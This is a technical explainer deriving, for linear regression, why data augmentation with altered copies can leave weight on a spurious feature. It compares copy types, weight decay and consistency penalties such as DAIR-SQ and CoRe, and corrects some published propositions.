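# Why data augmentation can leave a spurious feature in use: the linear-regression analysis

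## Regression, spurious features and augmented training data

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered versions of its examples. It can be used to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature, which is a part of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but will not do so later. For instance, a classifier of animal photographs may rely on the background, so its developers add pictures of the same animals against other backgrounds and train on all the pictures together. This takes little effort and often helps, but it can fail, and in linear regression one can calculate exactly when and by how much.

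The central example is a regression problem with two inputs, from an appendix to *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about neural networks. A model trained on both the original examples and altered copies generally keeps using the spurious feature, however many examples it receives.

### Least squares and two kinds of error

Regression means predicting a number, called the label, from a set of inputs. A linear predictor multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the average squared difference between prediction and label over a set of examples with known labels, so an error of 2 counts as much as four errors of 1. With unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the predictor, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the label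 given the inputs. Least squares therefore tends to use any input that shifts this mean, even if a person would think it irrelevant.

Least squares is a form of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines ERM in terms of a loss function, which measures how bad a prediction is given the true outcome. A predictor's population risk is its expected loss over the whole population, and its empirical risk is its average loss over the sample. ERM chooses the predictor with the lowest empirical risk from some family of predictors. The empirical risk can be computed from the sample, but the population risk depends on a distribution that is usually unknown. The usual justification for using empirical risk in place of population risk assumes that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution and that future cases will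 come from it too.

With few examples, the weights depend partly on which examples were sampled, so a second sample would give somewhat different weights. This variance shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the textbook setting with fixed inputs, the expected error of a correct linear model exceeds the minimum by σ²d/N, where d is the number of weights, N is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the label noise. With two weights and a noise variance of 0.25, the excess is 0.005 for a hundred examples and 0.00005 for ten thousand.

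Bias is the error that remains as N grows without limit. It can arise because the family of predictors is too poor to describe the data, or because the training population differs from the test population, in which case ERM converges to the minimiser of the wrong risk. Huang and colleagues calculate with expectations over the whole distribution, so their result involves no variance. Their description of the learner as "overfitting" to the spurious feature can therefore mislead. Overfitting ordinarily means a small-sample error that more data would remove, but more data of the same kind would not reduce this error.

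### Core and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) contains a thought experiment that has become a standard illustration. A network is trained to tell cows from camels on pictures where most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. It achieves a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach. The shape of the animal is the core feature and the landscape is the spurious one. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

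*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines this formally by splitting the input into two parts. The core features are the part whose distribution given the label is the same in training and at test time, and the spurious features are the part whose distribution given the label changes. *DDB* (2025) uses a causal definition instead, in which core features causally determine the correct label, while spurious ones correlate with it mainly through peculiarities of the dataset. Its example is the task of recognising blond hair in a collection of celebrity portraits where most of the blond people are women with long hair. The two definitions often pick out the same features, but the regression analysis needs only the first, because it depends on whether the relation between feature and label stays the same between training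 and test.

Large models still show the problem, although it is hard to measure. *SwordBench* (2026) uses the CounterAnimal photographs as one of its test sets. They include animals against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, do markedly worse on these than on animals in their usual habitat, but the background does not explain all of that drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked out the background and compared the two groups of photographs again. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps of around 10% and 6% barely changed. Perhaps the animals in the unusual pictures are simply harder to recognise.

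Removing the object and keeping its surroundings is a more direct test. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that answers questions about images, and in 56 to 65% of cases the model still answered that the object was present. The paper does not claim that the test isolates a single cause, but a model that gives this answer when only the surroundings remain is plainly using them.

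### Why the feature helps in training

Least squares gives a feature a nonzero weight only if the feature adds something to the prediction that the core feature lacks, so a feature can correlate with the label and still get zero weight.

Suppose the task is to estimate a cow's weight from a photograph. The core feature is the outline of her body, which predicts weight fairly well, though two cows with the same outline can still differ by many kilograms. Now suppose the farmer keeps heavy cattle in a green paddock and light ones in a dry paddock. If he sorts them by eye, going by the outline, the colour of the ground adds nothing for a learner that already has the outline. If he sorts them on a scale, green grass behind a slim cow suggests that she weighs more than she looks. The background then depends on the label itself, so it carries information about the part of the weight that the outline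 doesn't predict.

A spurious feature can also help prediction when it shares a cause with the target. For example, plentiful rain can make the fields greener and the cattle heavier than their outlines suggest. The greenness of the field then helps to predict the part of a cow's weight that its outline doesn't, even though the cow's weight didn't affect the grass. Neither this relationship nor the previous one necessarily holds on another farm.

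Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze a model in which the label depends on the core features and on independent noise. The spurious features may correlate with the core features but have no other link to the label. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they keep those features, replace the core features with an unrelated draw, and compute how much the prediction still covaries with the original label. They prove that for ordinary least squares this covariance is zero on average over the label noise. Adding a ridge penalty, which penalizes large weights, brings some reliance back. So without such a penalty, a spurious feature such as an image's background can correlate strongly with the label and still do no systematic harm.

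The farmer with the scale matches an example from Arjovsky and colleagues. Their core feature x has variance σ², the label is x plus noise that also has variance σ², and the spurious feature s is the label plus noise of variance 1. Least squares on both features gives x a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and s a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). At σ² = 10, one of the values they use, the weights are about 0.09 for x and 0.91 for s, even though x generates the label and s is only an effect of the label.

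In training, a predictor that uses x alone has a mean squared error of 10, and one that uses both features has an error of about 0.91. (The paper does not print these errors, but they follow from its weights.) If s is then zero in every test case, the predictor with both features has an error of about 18.3, against 10 for x alone. Its error is higher because it relied mostly on s in training, which reduced the weight on x from 1 to 0.09. The weight on s does no harm in these test cases, since it multiplies zero.

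### Copies and what they are supposed to do

Huang and colleagues distinguish augmentation that preserves the label from augmentation that changes it. Removing one of two zebras from a picture changes the answer to "how many zebras are there?" from two to one, while replacing only the landscape behind them leaves the answer unchanged. The regression example uses label-preserving augmentation. From here on, a "copy" is an augmented example that has the same label and core feature as its original but an altered spurious feature, such as the same cow with the same recorded weight on different ground.

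Augmented ERM trains on originals and copies together. The standard objective (DA-ERM) is half the loss on each original plus half the loss on its copy, averaged over the training set. Huang and colleagues tried other weightings in their first experiments, saw no significant effect on performance, and settled on equal weights. Copy-only training minimises the loss on the copies alone. It is less common, but it is a useful comparison because it separates the effect of imperfect copies from the effect of keeping the originals.

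Augmentation is meant to teach a model to ignore a feature by showing it the same label with that feature changed. Huang and colleagues write that the copies in their example "encourage the learned model to become invariant to the spurious feature", just before they show that the copies do not fully achieve this. Much of the field reasons similarly. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) write in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* that people commonly justify augmentation as a way to impose symmetries that would be hard to build into a model's architecture, or as a way to get more data. They doubt that either account is adequate, because even models trained extensively on shifted and rescaled images can react to a one-pixel shift when the input is far from the training distribution. They propose instead that augmentation changes how easily a network learns each feature. Blurring, for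 example, removes much of the fine texture of grass, so the cow becomes easier to learn than the grass.

In regression, augmentation would force the weight on the spurious feature to zero if a linear predictor had to fit every example exactly. An original and its copy have the same label and core feature but different values of the spurious feature, so a linear predictor can fit both only if it ignores the spurious feature. It must then predict the label from the core feature alone, which is impossible to do exactly when there is label noise. Least squares does not require an exact fit. It minimizes the average squared error over the mixture of originals and copies, and the minimum need not be at zero spurious weight.

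### Notation

The example in Huang and colleagues has one core feature x and one spurious feature s. The label is y = x + ε, where the label noise ε is the part of y that x cannot predict. This relation is the same everywhere, and only the spurious feature changes:

- in the originals, s = y
- in the copies, s = a·y + n
- at test time, s = 0

The first line makes the example extreme because it places the label itself among the inputs. In the second line, a is the retained correlation, the multiple of the label that remains in the spurious feature after the alteration, and n is new noise from the alteration. When a = 1 and there is no noise, the copy is identical to the original. When a = 0, the copy's spurious feature is unrelated to the label, and when a is negative, the correlation is reversed. An editor who halves the difference between each field's greenness and the average produces copies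 with a = 0.5. The random quantities x, ε and n are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | core feature, with variance σ_x² |
| s | spurious feature |
| y | label |
| ε | label noise, with variance σ_ε² |
| a | retained correlation in the copies |
| n | copy noise, with variance σ_n² |
| p | share of originals in the training data |
| w_x, w_s | weights on the core and the spurious feature |

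The prediction is w_x·x + w_s·s. The pooled data are a mixture of originals, with share p, and copies, with share 1 − p, and with unlimited data training minimises the population risk

R(w_x, w_s) = p·E[(w_x·x + w_s·y − y)²] + (1 − p)·E[(w_x·x + w_s·(a·y + n) − y)²],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. Setting p = 1 gives plain ERM on the originals, p = ½ gives augmented ERM in its standard form, and p = 0 gives copy-only training.

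The best predictor that uses x alone has w_x = 1 and w_s = 0. Its test error is σ_ε², the variance of the label noise, and no predictor can do better when s is zero. Excess test error is a trained predictor's test error minus σ_ε².

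## When altered copies do remove the feature

With the values that Huang and colleagues simulate (σ_x² = 1, σ_ε² = 0.25, σ_n² = 0.1, a = 0.5, and one copy per original), augmented ERM leaves a weight w_s of about 0.70 on the spurious feature. The weight depends on the kind of copy, and one kind reduces it to zero. Huang and colleagues claim only that augmented ERM "cannot generally recover optimal performance", which allows for exceptions. Finding them requires a formula for w_s that holds for any share of originals and any retained correlation, which the paper does not contain. The derivation below is new, as are the figures without a named source.

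### Regressing s on x first

By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, least squares with two inputs reduces to least squares with one input at a time. The weight on s can be found by predicting s from x with a straight line, keeping the remainder, and regressing the label on it. In the cattle example, the remainder is how much greener the field is than predicted from the cow's outline.

In the originals s = x + ε, and in the copies s = a·x + a·ε + n. The best straight line for s given x in the pooled data has the slope

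m = p + (1 − p)a,

which is the average multiple of the label that s carries across the pool. The remainder r = s − m·x is then

- in the originals, r = (1 − p)(1 − a)·x + ε
- in the copies, r = −p(1 − a)·x + a·ε + n

Some of x is left over in both groups because one line cannot fit both, but the leftovers have opposite signs and their covariances with x cancel over the pool. The covariance of r with the label therefore comes from ε alone. It equals p·σ_ε² from the originals plus (1 − p)·a·σ_ε² from the copies, or m·σ_ε² in total. Dividing by the variance of r gives

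w_s = m·σ_ε² / V, with V = p(1 − p)(1 − a)²σ_x² + (p + (1 − p)a²)σ_ε² + (1 − p)σ_n²,

and the weight on the core feature is w_x = 1 − m·w_s. For p = ½ these are the weights that Huang and colleagues derive.

If there is label noise and the copy noise is finite, w_s is zero only when m is zero, which means a = −p/(1 − p). The originals contribute a positive covariance between s and ε, so the copies have to contribute an equal negative one, and copies that carry no information about the label are not enough.

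However, altered copies that nearly remove the feature leave little excess test error. When s is zero at test time, the excess error is σ_x²(1 − w_x)², which equals σ_x²(m²σ_ε²/V)². It grows roughly with the fourth power of m as long as V changes slowly. With equal shares and a = −0.5, halfway between no correlation and full reversal, w_s is about 0.08 and the excess error is about 0.0004.

### What different edits achieve

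The table uses the same variances as before and one copy per original.

| Copies | a | σ_n² | w_s | w_x | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half the correlation kept | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| s replaced by independent noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.022 |
| s erased (set to zero) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.028 |
| s shuffled across examples | 0 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.004 |
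| s reversed | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Shuffling gives each copy the spurious feature of another example, as when an editor pastes each cow onto a randomly chosen field from the collection. In the formula, this is independent noise with the same variance as the label, 1.25. Shuffling works better than the weaker noise in the second row because a predictor that relies on s makes larger errors on the copies.

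Erasing the feature does slightly worse than weak noise, although the erased copies look exactly like the test cases. In an erased copy, w_s multiplies zero, so the error on that copy doesn't depend on w_s, and only the originals determine it. Adding more erased copies per original brings w_x close to 1 and the excess test error close to zero, but lowers w_s only to 0.2. The predictor then still responds to s when s is nonzero, even though it does well when s is zero.

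In *Entangled by Design*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for models that take a set of labelled examples as input and predict new cases without retraining. One of these models runs a ridge regression on the examples. Their illustration is a hospital where an artefact of the measuring equipment correlates with patients' recovery because both depend on unmeasured demographics. To measure reliance, they divide how far predictions move when they swap the spurious part of the input by how far predictions move when they swap the core part. When they added copies that kept only the core part, this ratio rose from 3.56 to 4.00 for the ridge model, even though the error at new sites fell by 26%. In their set-up the core and spurious parts are independent, so erasing s in half of the examples halves both its covariance with the label and its variance. With unlimited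 data and a negligible ridge penalty, the weight on s would therefore not change.

Reversed copies are the exception that Huang and colleagues' wording permits but does not name. In their expression for the test error, the excess has a factor (a + 1)⁴, so it vanishes at a = −1, the case of reversed copies. Huang and colleagues compare augmented ERM with their own method, which also penalises the model for treating an original and its copy differently. Because the excess can vanish, their proof shows only that augmented ERM does no better than this method, not that it does strictly worse. Reversal also works far beyond this example. If every original has one copy with s replaced by −s and everything else unchanged, s is uncorrelated with every other quantity in the pool, whatever its relation to them in the originals. For a background with only two values, coded +1 and −1, reversal means switching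 the background in every picture. Reversing a continuous feature is harder, because a field that was greener than average has to become drier than average by the same amount.

*NeuronTune* (2025), a paper on correcting trained classifiers, contains a closely related lemma. In its data model, the spurious feature is the label plus noise in a share p of the examples and the negated label plus noise in the rest. The lemma gives a spurious weight proportional to 2p − 1, which is zero when the two groups are equally large. The proof finds the best core weight for each group separately, although the model has only one, and so omits the term 4p(1 − p)σ_x² from the denominator. The result is exact at p = ½ and p = 1 but overstates the reliance in between. For p = 0.95, with the variances used here, it gives 0.64 instead of 0.42. *NeuronTune* treats p as a property of the collected data and notes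 that it is hard to control in practice, but someone who can produce reversed copies can control it.

The right amount of reversal depends on the number of copies. With k copies per original, p is 1/(k + 1) and the condition becomes a = −1/k, so with three copies, the feature in each should carry the label at a third of its original strength and with the opposite sign. Three fully reversed copies reverse the feature too much and leave a weight of about −0.12. With independent noise, more copies always help. The weight is 0.29 with one copy per original, 0.12 with nine and 0.02 with ninety-nine. Giving the copies more weight in the loss has the same effect as making more of them, so the weighting matters a good deal here, unlike in Huang and colleagues' first experiments.

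Discarding the originals sets p to zero and leaves w_s = a·σ_ε²/(a²σ_ε² + σ_n²). Copies with independent noise work best without the originals, because the weight is then exactly zero. Copies with a = 0.5 give a weight of 0.77, higher than the 0.70 of augmented ERM. The excess test error still falls from 0.27 to 0.15, because the average multiple m falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Reversed copies need the originals in the pool. Without them, the weight is −0.71 and the learner relies on the reversed relation.

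### Copy noise as a ridge penalty

Expanding the squared error on the copies gives the term (1 − p)·σ_n²·w_s². This is the only term in the risk that involves the copy noise n, because n is independent of x and ε. It is exactly a ridge penalty on the spurious weight, with no penalty on the core weight.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, analysed a neural network trained on inputs with added random noise of mean zero and variance η², uncorrelated between inputs. Expanding the network's output in powers of the noise and averaging gives the ordinary error plus η² times an extra term. That term contains the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input and a second part involving the output's curvature. At the minimum the curvature part vanishes to order η², so training with small noise amounts to penalising steep slopes. A linear predictor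 has no curvature and its slopes are its weights, so the equivalence holds for it with noise of any size.

One can also start with a penalty and construct data that has the same effect. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) restates the known result that ridge regression with strength λ is equivalent to ordinary least squares with a few invented rows added to the data. Each invented row has √λ in one input, zero in all the others and a label of zero, so its squared error is λ times the square of that input's weight. These rows need not look like real examples.

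More general augmentation combines a shift with a penalty. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) splits its effect on the input covariance into a part from the average altered feature and an added variance that generally differs between directions. In the present example, the average altered feature is a·y, and the added variance affects only s. Adding noise to x instead would not help, because it would penalise the core weight. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) gives a related condition for models with hidden causes, where augmentation reduces the bias only if it perturbs the spurious features.

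A ridge penalty shrinks a weight without making it zero. Vlontzos and colleagues prove, for ridge regression without copies, that a spurious feature correlated with the label has a nonzero weight at every finite penalty strength, however many examples are used. Huang and colleagues note that, in their own example, augmented ERM recovers the right predictor as σ_n² grows without limit. With a = 0.5 and equal shares, the noise variance has to reach about 5.2, roughly four times the variance of the label, before the excess test error drops to 1% of the label noise. For photographs, the copies would need backgrounds far more varied than any in the collection.

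### Why weight decay does not close the gap

Weight decay is a ridge penalty on all the weights at once, and people often add it by default. Proposition 6 in Huang and colleagues adds (γ/2)(w_x² + w_s²) to the augmented objective and states that the solution still differs from the right one. The paper omits the proof, and the formula it prints has different denominators for the two weights, which cannot be correct because both weights solve the same pair of linear equations. Writing λ for γ/2 and solving again gives

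w_s = m[σ_x²σ_ε² + λ(σ_x² + σ_ε²)] / D

w_x = σ_x²[p(1 − p)(1 − a)²(σ_x² + σ_ε²) + (1 − p)σ_n² + λ] / D

with D = (σ_x² + λ)[(p + (1 − p)a²)(σ_x² + σ_ε²) + (1 − p)σ_n² + λ] − m²σ_x⁴.

The first printed denominator matches this one if σ_x² = 1 and the shares are equal. The second is missing the term γσ_n². Neither slip affects the conclusion, because w_s is positive whenever m is positive, no matter how large λ is.

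Weight decay helps little. For a = 0.5, the best possible strength is λ ≈ 0.1, which raises w_x from 0.477 to 0.494 and lowers the excess test error from 0.27 to 0.26. If the copies have independent noise instead, the same penalty increases w_s from 0.29 to 0.31, reduces w_x from 0.85 to 0.77 and more than doubles the excess error, from 0.022 to 0.054. The penalty shrinks the weight on x, and the weight on s grows to make up some of the lost prediction because s is correlated with x in the originals. This is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's result that a ridge penalty can bring back reliance on a correlated feature.

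The paper names one exception to Proposition 6: infinite copy noise with no weight decay. Reversed copies with no weight decay are another. With weight decay, reversed copies still give w_s = 0, but w_x falls to σ_x²/(σ_x² + λ).

### Several spurious features

Proposition 7 in Huang and colleagues extends the example to any number of core and spurious features. The label is the sum of the core features plus noise. In the originals, each spurious feature is some multiple v_j of the label plus noise, and in the copies it is another multiple u_j of the label plus noise. According to the proposition, augmented ERM cannot reach the best test error except in "certain corner cases", such as infinite noise in the originals or in the copies. The argument is that the right predictor would have to satisfy more conditions than generic values of the multiples and variances allow.

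A predictor that uses only the core features, with the right weights, has error ε on every example. Least squares returns this predictor only if every spurious feature has zero pooled covariance with ε, which means p·v_j + (1 − p)·u_j = 0 for every j. With equal shares, this requires u_j = −v_j, so the altered copies must reverse every spurious feature's covariance with ε.

Reversing only some of the spurious features can be worse than reversing none. Suppose two spurious features both equal the label in the originals, and there is one core feature with the usual variances. If the copies replace both spurious features with independent noise of variance 0.1, each gets a weight of about 0.16 and the excess test error is 0.024. If the copies instead reverse the first feature, again with noise of variance 0.1, and still randomise the second, the first feature's weight becomes about −0.48, the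 second's becomes about 1.00, and the excess error rises to 0.25.

This happens because the two features together now predict the label in both groups. Subtracting half of the first feature from the second gives half the label in the originals, where both features equal the label. In the copies, where the first feature is reversed, it gives half the label plus some noise. An editor who reverses the greenness of the fields but only randomises the weather could therefore end up with a worse model than one who randomises both.

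### Whether linearity is to blame

A more flexible learner can treat originals and copies differently, but this doesn't reliably prevent the failure. With unlimited data, a fully flexible learner predicts the mean of y given x and s. If it can distinguish originals from copies using x and s, it can use s on the originals and ignore it elsewhere.

Reversed copies, which are ideal for a linear learner, then become the worst choice in the table. Take equal shares and no copy noise, so that s is y in the originals and −y in the copies. The size of the label is then always the size of s, and only its sign is in doubt. An original with these values of x and s would need label noise of s − x, while a copy would need −s − x. Comparing the two Gaussian densities gives odds of exp(2xs/σ_ε²) that the example is an original, and the mean of the label works out as

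s·tanh(xs/σ_ε²),

where tanh is a smooth switch from −1 to 1. For x = 1 and s = −1.3 the prediction is almost exactly 1.3. On the training pool this predictor has a mean squared error of about 0.07, against 0.25 for the best linear one.

At test time s is zero, so the formula predicts zero for every value of x. Its error equals the variance of the label, 1.25, the same as if it had been trained on the originals alone. The linear learner trained on the same pool has the lowest possible error, 0.25. A network might do somewhat better than the formula, because the training data contain very few examples with a large x and an s near zero, so its predictions there would depend on how it extrapolates.

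Copies with independent noise help a flexible learner more than a linear one. When x is 2 and s is 2.3, the example is almost certainly an original, so the flexible learner predicts 2.3. If s is 0.1 instead, the example is almost certainly a copy, and it predicts 2. The test cases have s = 0 and mostly resemble copies, so the excess test error is about 0.008, compared with 0.022 for the linear learner. With erased copies the excess is zero, because the learner can use x whenever s is exactly zero and rely entirely on s otherwise. It then reaches the best possible test error while still relying on the feature as much as before wherever it is present.

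A flexible learner will ignore s everywhere only if ε averages zero in the pool at every combination of x and s, which is a much stronger condition than zero covariance. One way to meet it is to reflect s around x instead of around zero, so that a copy has s = 2x − y. This keeps the part of s that follows the core feature and reverses only the label noise. But to do this, the editor would already need to know what the core feature predicts. Training only on copies with independent noise also meets the condition, for both linear and flexible learners.

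Vlontzos and colleagues prove their result only for ridge regression, and they note that a nonlinear method could in principle avoid it by modelling which site each example came from. They also tested TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables, and saw no sign of this. They then added copies that kept the label but took the spurious part from another site, which is close to shuffling. In the setting with the strongest spurious signal, the ridge model's reliance ratio fell from 3.56 to 0.93, and its error at new sites fell from 5.15 to 3.39. TabPFN's ratio fell much further, from 5.78 to 0.07, but its error rose slightly, from 3.49 to 3.54.

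Reliance fell more than the argument above would predict, but the error was no better than predicted. In the paper's data, the spurious part is independent of the core part before and after the swap, so x and s together give little information about whether an example is a copy. The best predictor on the pool would then keep about half of its original weight on s. TabPFN kept almost none, perhaps because it had only 64 examples and their copies and treated a weak correlation as noise. The paper suggests that TabPFN treats each pair as evidence that s doesn't matter, but doesn't test this separately. On measurements of pancreatic cells, where the spurious part had to be estimated and an artificial link between it and the label was added, the same kind of copies cut the reliance ratio by 89%, while the error at new sites rose from 1.74 to 9.12. The paper attributes the increase to swapped examples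 that don't resemble the output of any real measuring technology.

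## Penalising disagreement between an example and its copy

Augmented ERM does not use the pairing between each copy and its original. Its objective is an average over all the originals and copies, so its value does not depend on which copy belongs to which original. The pairing is useful because an original and its copy differ only in the spurious feature, so any difference between the two predictions must come from that feature. A consistency penalty adds a term to the training objective that penalises such differences. The calculations for the regression example below are new unless a source is named.

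### Comparing the two predictions

A prediction-level penalty squares the difference between the two predictions and averages it over the pairs. If the original has the spurious feature s and its copy has s', the core term w_x·x cancels in the difference, which leaves

λ·E[(w_s·s − w_s·s')²] = λ·D·w_s², with D = E[(s − s')²] = (1 − a)²(σ_x² + σ_ε²) + σ_n².

Here λ is the strength of the consistency penalty. The result is a ridge penalty on the spurious weight alone. Adding it to the pooled risk changes the earlier solution in one place:

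w_s = m·σ_ε² / (V + λD), and still w_x = 1 − m·w_s.

With the usual values (σ_x² = 1, σ_ε² = 0.25, σ_n² = 0.1, a = 0.5 and equal shares), D is 0.4125, and the weights change as follows.

| λ | w_s | w_x | Test error | Error on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.698 | 0.477 | 0.524 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.794 | 0.293 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.968 | 0.251 | 0.229 |
| 100 | 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.250 | 0.248 |

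The lowest possible test error is 0.25. No finite λ makes w_s exactly zero, but for large λ the excess test error falls as 1/λ², and at λ ≈ 6 it is down to 1% of the label noise. Reaching that level without the penalty required copies with a noise variance of about 5.2. A penalty of strength λ has the same effect on the weights as adding noise of variance 2λD to the copies. Setting λ = 10 is therefore equivalent to raising the noise variance from 0.1 to about 8.4, but without having to generate such unnatural images.

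Unlike weight decay, the consistency penalty leaves the core weight free to grow as the spurious weight falls.

The penalty also works when the copies keep the whole correlation. Suppose a = 1, so that the copy's spurious feature is the label plus noise of variance 0.1. The copies then do little to improve augmented ERM, which gives s a weight of 0.83 and has a test error of 0.94. A penalty with λ = 10 reduces the error to 0.29, and λ = 100 reduces it to 0.251. The penalty depends on how s differs within a pair, and the noise alone makes s differ.

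### Comparing the two losses

Huang and colleagues compare losses instead of predictions. They call their method data augmented loss invariant regularization (DAIR), and the version they recommend, DAIR-SQ, minimises

½·loss + ½·loss' + λ·(√loss − √loss')²,

where loss' is the loss on the copy. For squared error, the square root of the loss is the absolute value of the residual, which is the label minus the prediction. The penalty is therefore zero when the model makes errors of the same size on the original and the copy.

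They use losses because an alteration sometimes should change the label. In the zebra-counting example, a penalty on differences between predictions would push the model towards giving the same count for both pictures. In another of their examples, a user books a taxi to the airport in the original dialogue and to the bus station in the copy. A model that has to record the destination must give different outputs, but it can be equally confident in the correct output both times, which is what equal losses mean when the loss is a negative log-probability.

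When the label stays the same, the loss-level penalty equals the prediction-level one if both residuals have the same sign, and is smaller if the signs differ. In the example above, DAIR-SQ with λ = 1 leaves a weight of about 0.33 on s and a test error of about 0.31, compared with 0.275 and 0.293 for the prediction-level penalty. At λ = 10 the two methods give nearly the same result.

According to Proposition 5 in the paper, DAIR-SQ reaches the best possible test error as the number of examples and λ grow without limit. In the proof, the objective stays finite as λ goes to infinity only if the losses on each original and its copy are equal in almost every case. The paper says this forces w_s to be zero. The label is then regressed on the core feature alone, which gives w_x = 1. Proposition 7 extends the argument to several core and spurious features.

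For finite λ, Proposition 3 bounds the trained model's average disagreement, as the penalty measures it. The trained model's objective can't be higher than that of any other model. A model with equal losses on every pair has zero penalty, so its objective is just its average loss. The trained model's average disagreement is therefore at most that loss divided by λ. In the regression example, the right predictor has equal losses on every pair and an average loss of 0.25, so the bound is 0.25/λ. For a classifier with K classes, Huang and colleagues use the model with all weights at zero, which gives every class the same probability, and get a bound of log(K)/λ.

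This bound limits the disagreement between losses, which is not quite the same as limiting the reliance on s. With the prediction-level penalty, the same argument limits the weight on s to w_s² ≤ σ_ε²/(λD). This limit is loose, since at λ = 100 it allows a weight of up to 0.078, while the actual weight is 0.0045.

The paper also considers penalising the absolute difference |loss − loss'|. This penalty is never smaller than the DAIR-SQ penalty, and it can be much larger when both losses are large, as they are early in training. Huang and colleagues argue that DAIR-SQ therefore lets a network fit the originals first and enforces consistency later. In their test on coloured digits, the absolute-difference penalty dominated training from the start, and the classification loss stayed at the level of random guessing.

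### Copies without noise

The step from equal losses to w_s = 0 can fail. Equal squared residuals mean that the residuals are either equal or opposite, and the proof overlooks the second possibility. If the copies have no noise (σ_n² = 0), the weights

w_x = 0, w_s = 2/(1 + a)

give opposite residuals on every pair. For a = 0.5 the spurious weight is 4/3. The original has s = y, so the prediction is 4/3 of the label and overshoots by a third. The copy has s = y/2, so the prediction is 2/3 of the label and undershoots by a third. The two losses are always equal, and the penalty is zero for every λ.

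These weights also fit the training data better than the right ones, with an average loss of 1.25/9 ≈ 0.139 compared with 0.25, so their DAIR-SQ objective is lower however large λ is. At test time s is zero and the model predicts zero for every x, which gives an error of 1.25. Augmented ERM without the penalty does much better on the same data.

With the variances used here, the wrong weights have a lower loss than the right predictor for any a between about 0.38 and 1. Below 0.38 the right predictor has the lower loss, but for large λ the wrong weights remain a local minimum, where training could get stuck. Fully reversed copies (a = −1) avoid this problem, because no finite weight then gives opposite residuals.

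Any noise in the copies rules out the wrong solution as λ goes to infinity, because an independent random term in only one of the residuals prevents their sizes from always matching. With little noise, however, λ has to be large. If the noise variance is 0.001, the wrong weights have the lower objective until λ reaches about 64. Huang and colleagues simulate a noise variance of 0.1 with λ = 100, and their fitted line almost coincides with the optimal one, as it should at that noise level. But Proposition 5 doesn't exclude a variance of zero, and Proposition 7 is explicitly stated for any noise variances. Both need the added condition that the spurious features are noisy, though in Proposition 7 noise in either the originals or the copies is enough.

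The prediction-level penalty needs no such condition here. It is zero only when w_s is zero, as long as the copies differ from the originals at all. It is also convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global one.

The failure depends on squared error, which gives the same loss for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size. With two classes and logistic loss, the loss for a given label always falls as the model's score for that label rises, so equal losses imply equal scores. Huang and colleagues train mostly classifiers and text generators, where opposite residuals do not arise in this form.

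For regression, a simple fix is to compare signed residuals. If the original and the copy have the same label, the difference between their residuals is the difference between their predictions, so the penalty is the same as the prediction-level one. The comparison still makes sense if the label changes by a known amount. Suppose an editor enlarges a cow's outline and adds 50 kilograms to her recorded weight to match. A correct model raises its prediction by 50 kilograms and its residual stays the same, but a prediction-level penalty would penalise the change.

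### Conditional variance penalties

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, had already proposed penalties on both predictions and losses. Their method, CoRe, groups images that show the same object and have the same label, such as several photographs of one person wearing glasses. It adds the average variance of the predictions within these groups to the training objective. In a group of two, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so for an original and its copy, CoRe's penalty is the prediction-level penalty at a quarter of the strength. A second version uses the variance of the loss within each group. Because all images in a group have the same label, neither version covers copies whose label should change.

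Their comparison method, the "pooled estimator", trains on all the images and ignores the groups. When the images include altered copies, this is augmented ERM, and in one of their experiments it fails as the regression analysis would predict. The task is to decide whether a person in a portrait wears glasses. They compressed the pictures with glasses in the training set to lower their quality, and did the same to the pictures without glasses in the test set. A convolutional network had an error of 2% on new pictures with the training pattern but 65% on pictures with the pattern reversed.

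They then copied 5,000 of the pictures with glasses, drawing each copy's compression level from the same distribution as before. When they simply pooled the copies with the originals, the error on the reversed pictures was essentially unchanged. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen explain that adding the copies did not change the association between quality and glasses. This closely resembles the case a = 1 above, where the copies differ from their originals but keep the correlation. When they used the same pairs in the penalty, the error fell from 65% to 13%.

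They also prove a general result for logistic regression in which the spurious features affect the image linearly. If these features can shift by any amount at test time, the pooled estimator has an infinite worst-case loss. As the sample grows, CoRe with an infinite penalty approaches the lowest worst-case loss that any weights can achieve. An infinite penalty requires the weights to give both images in each pair the same score, so the weights must ignore the direction in which the two images differ. Once the pairs cover every direction in which the spurious features can move the image, the weights cannot rely on these features.

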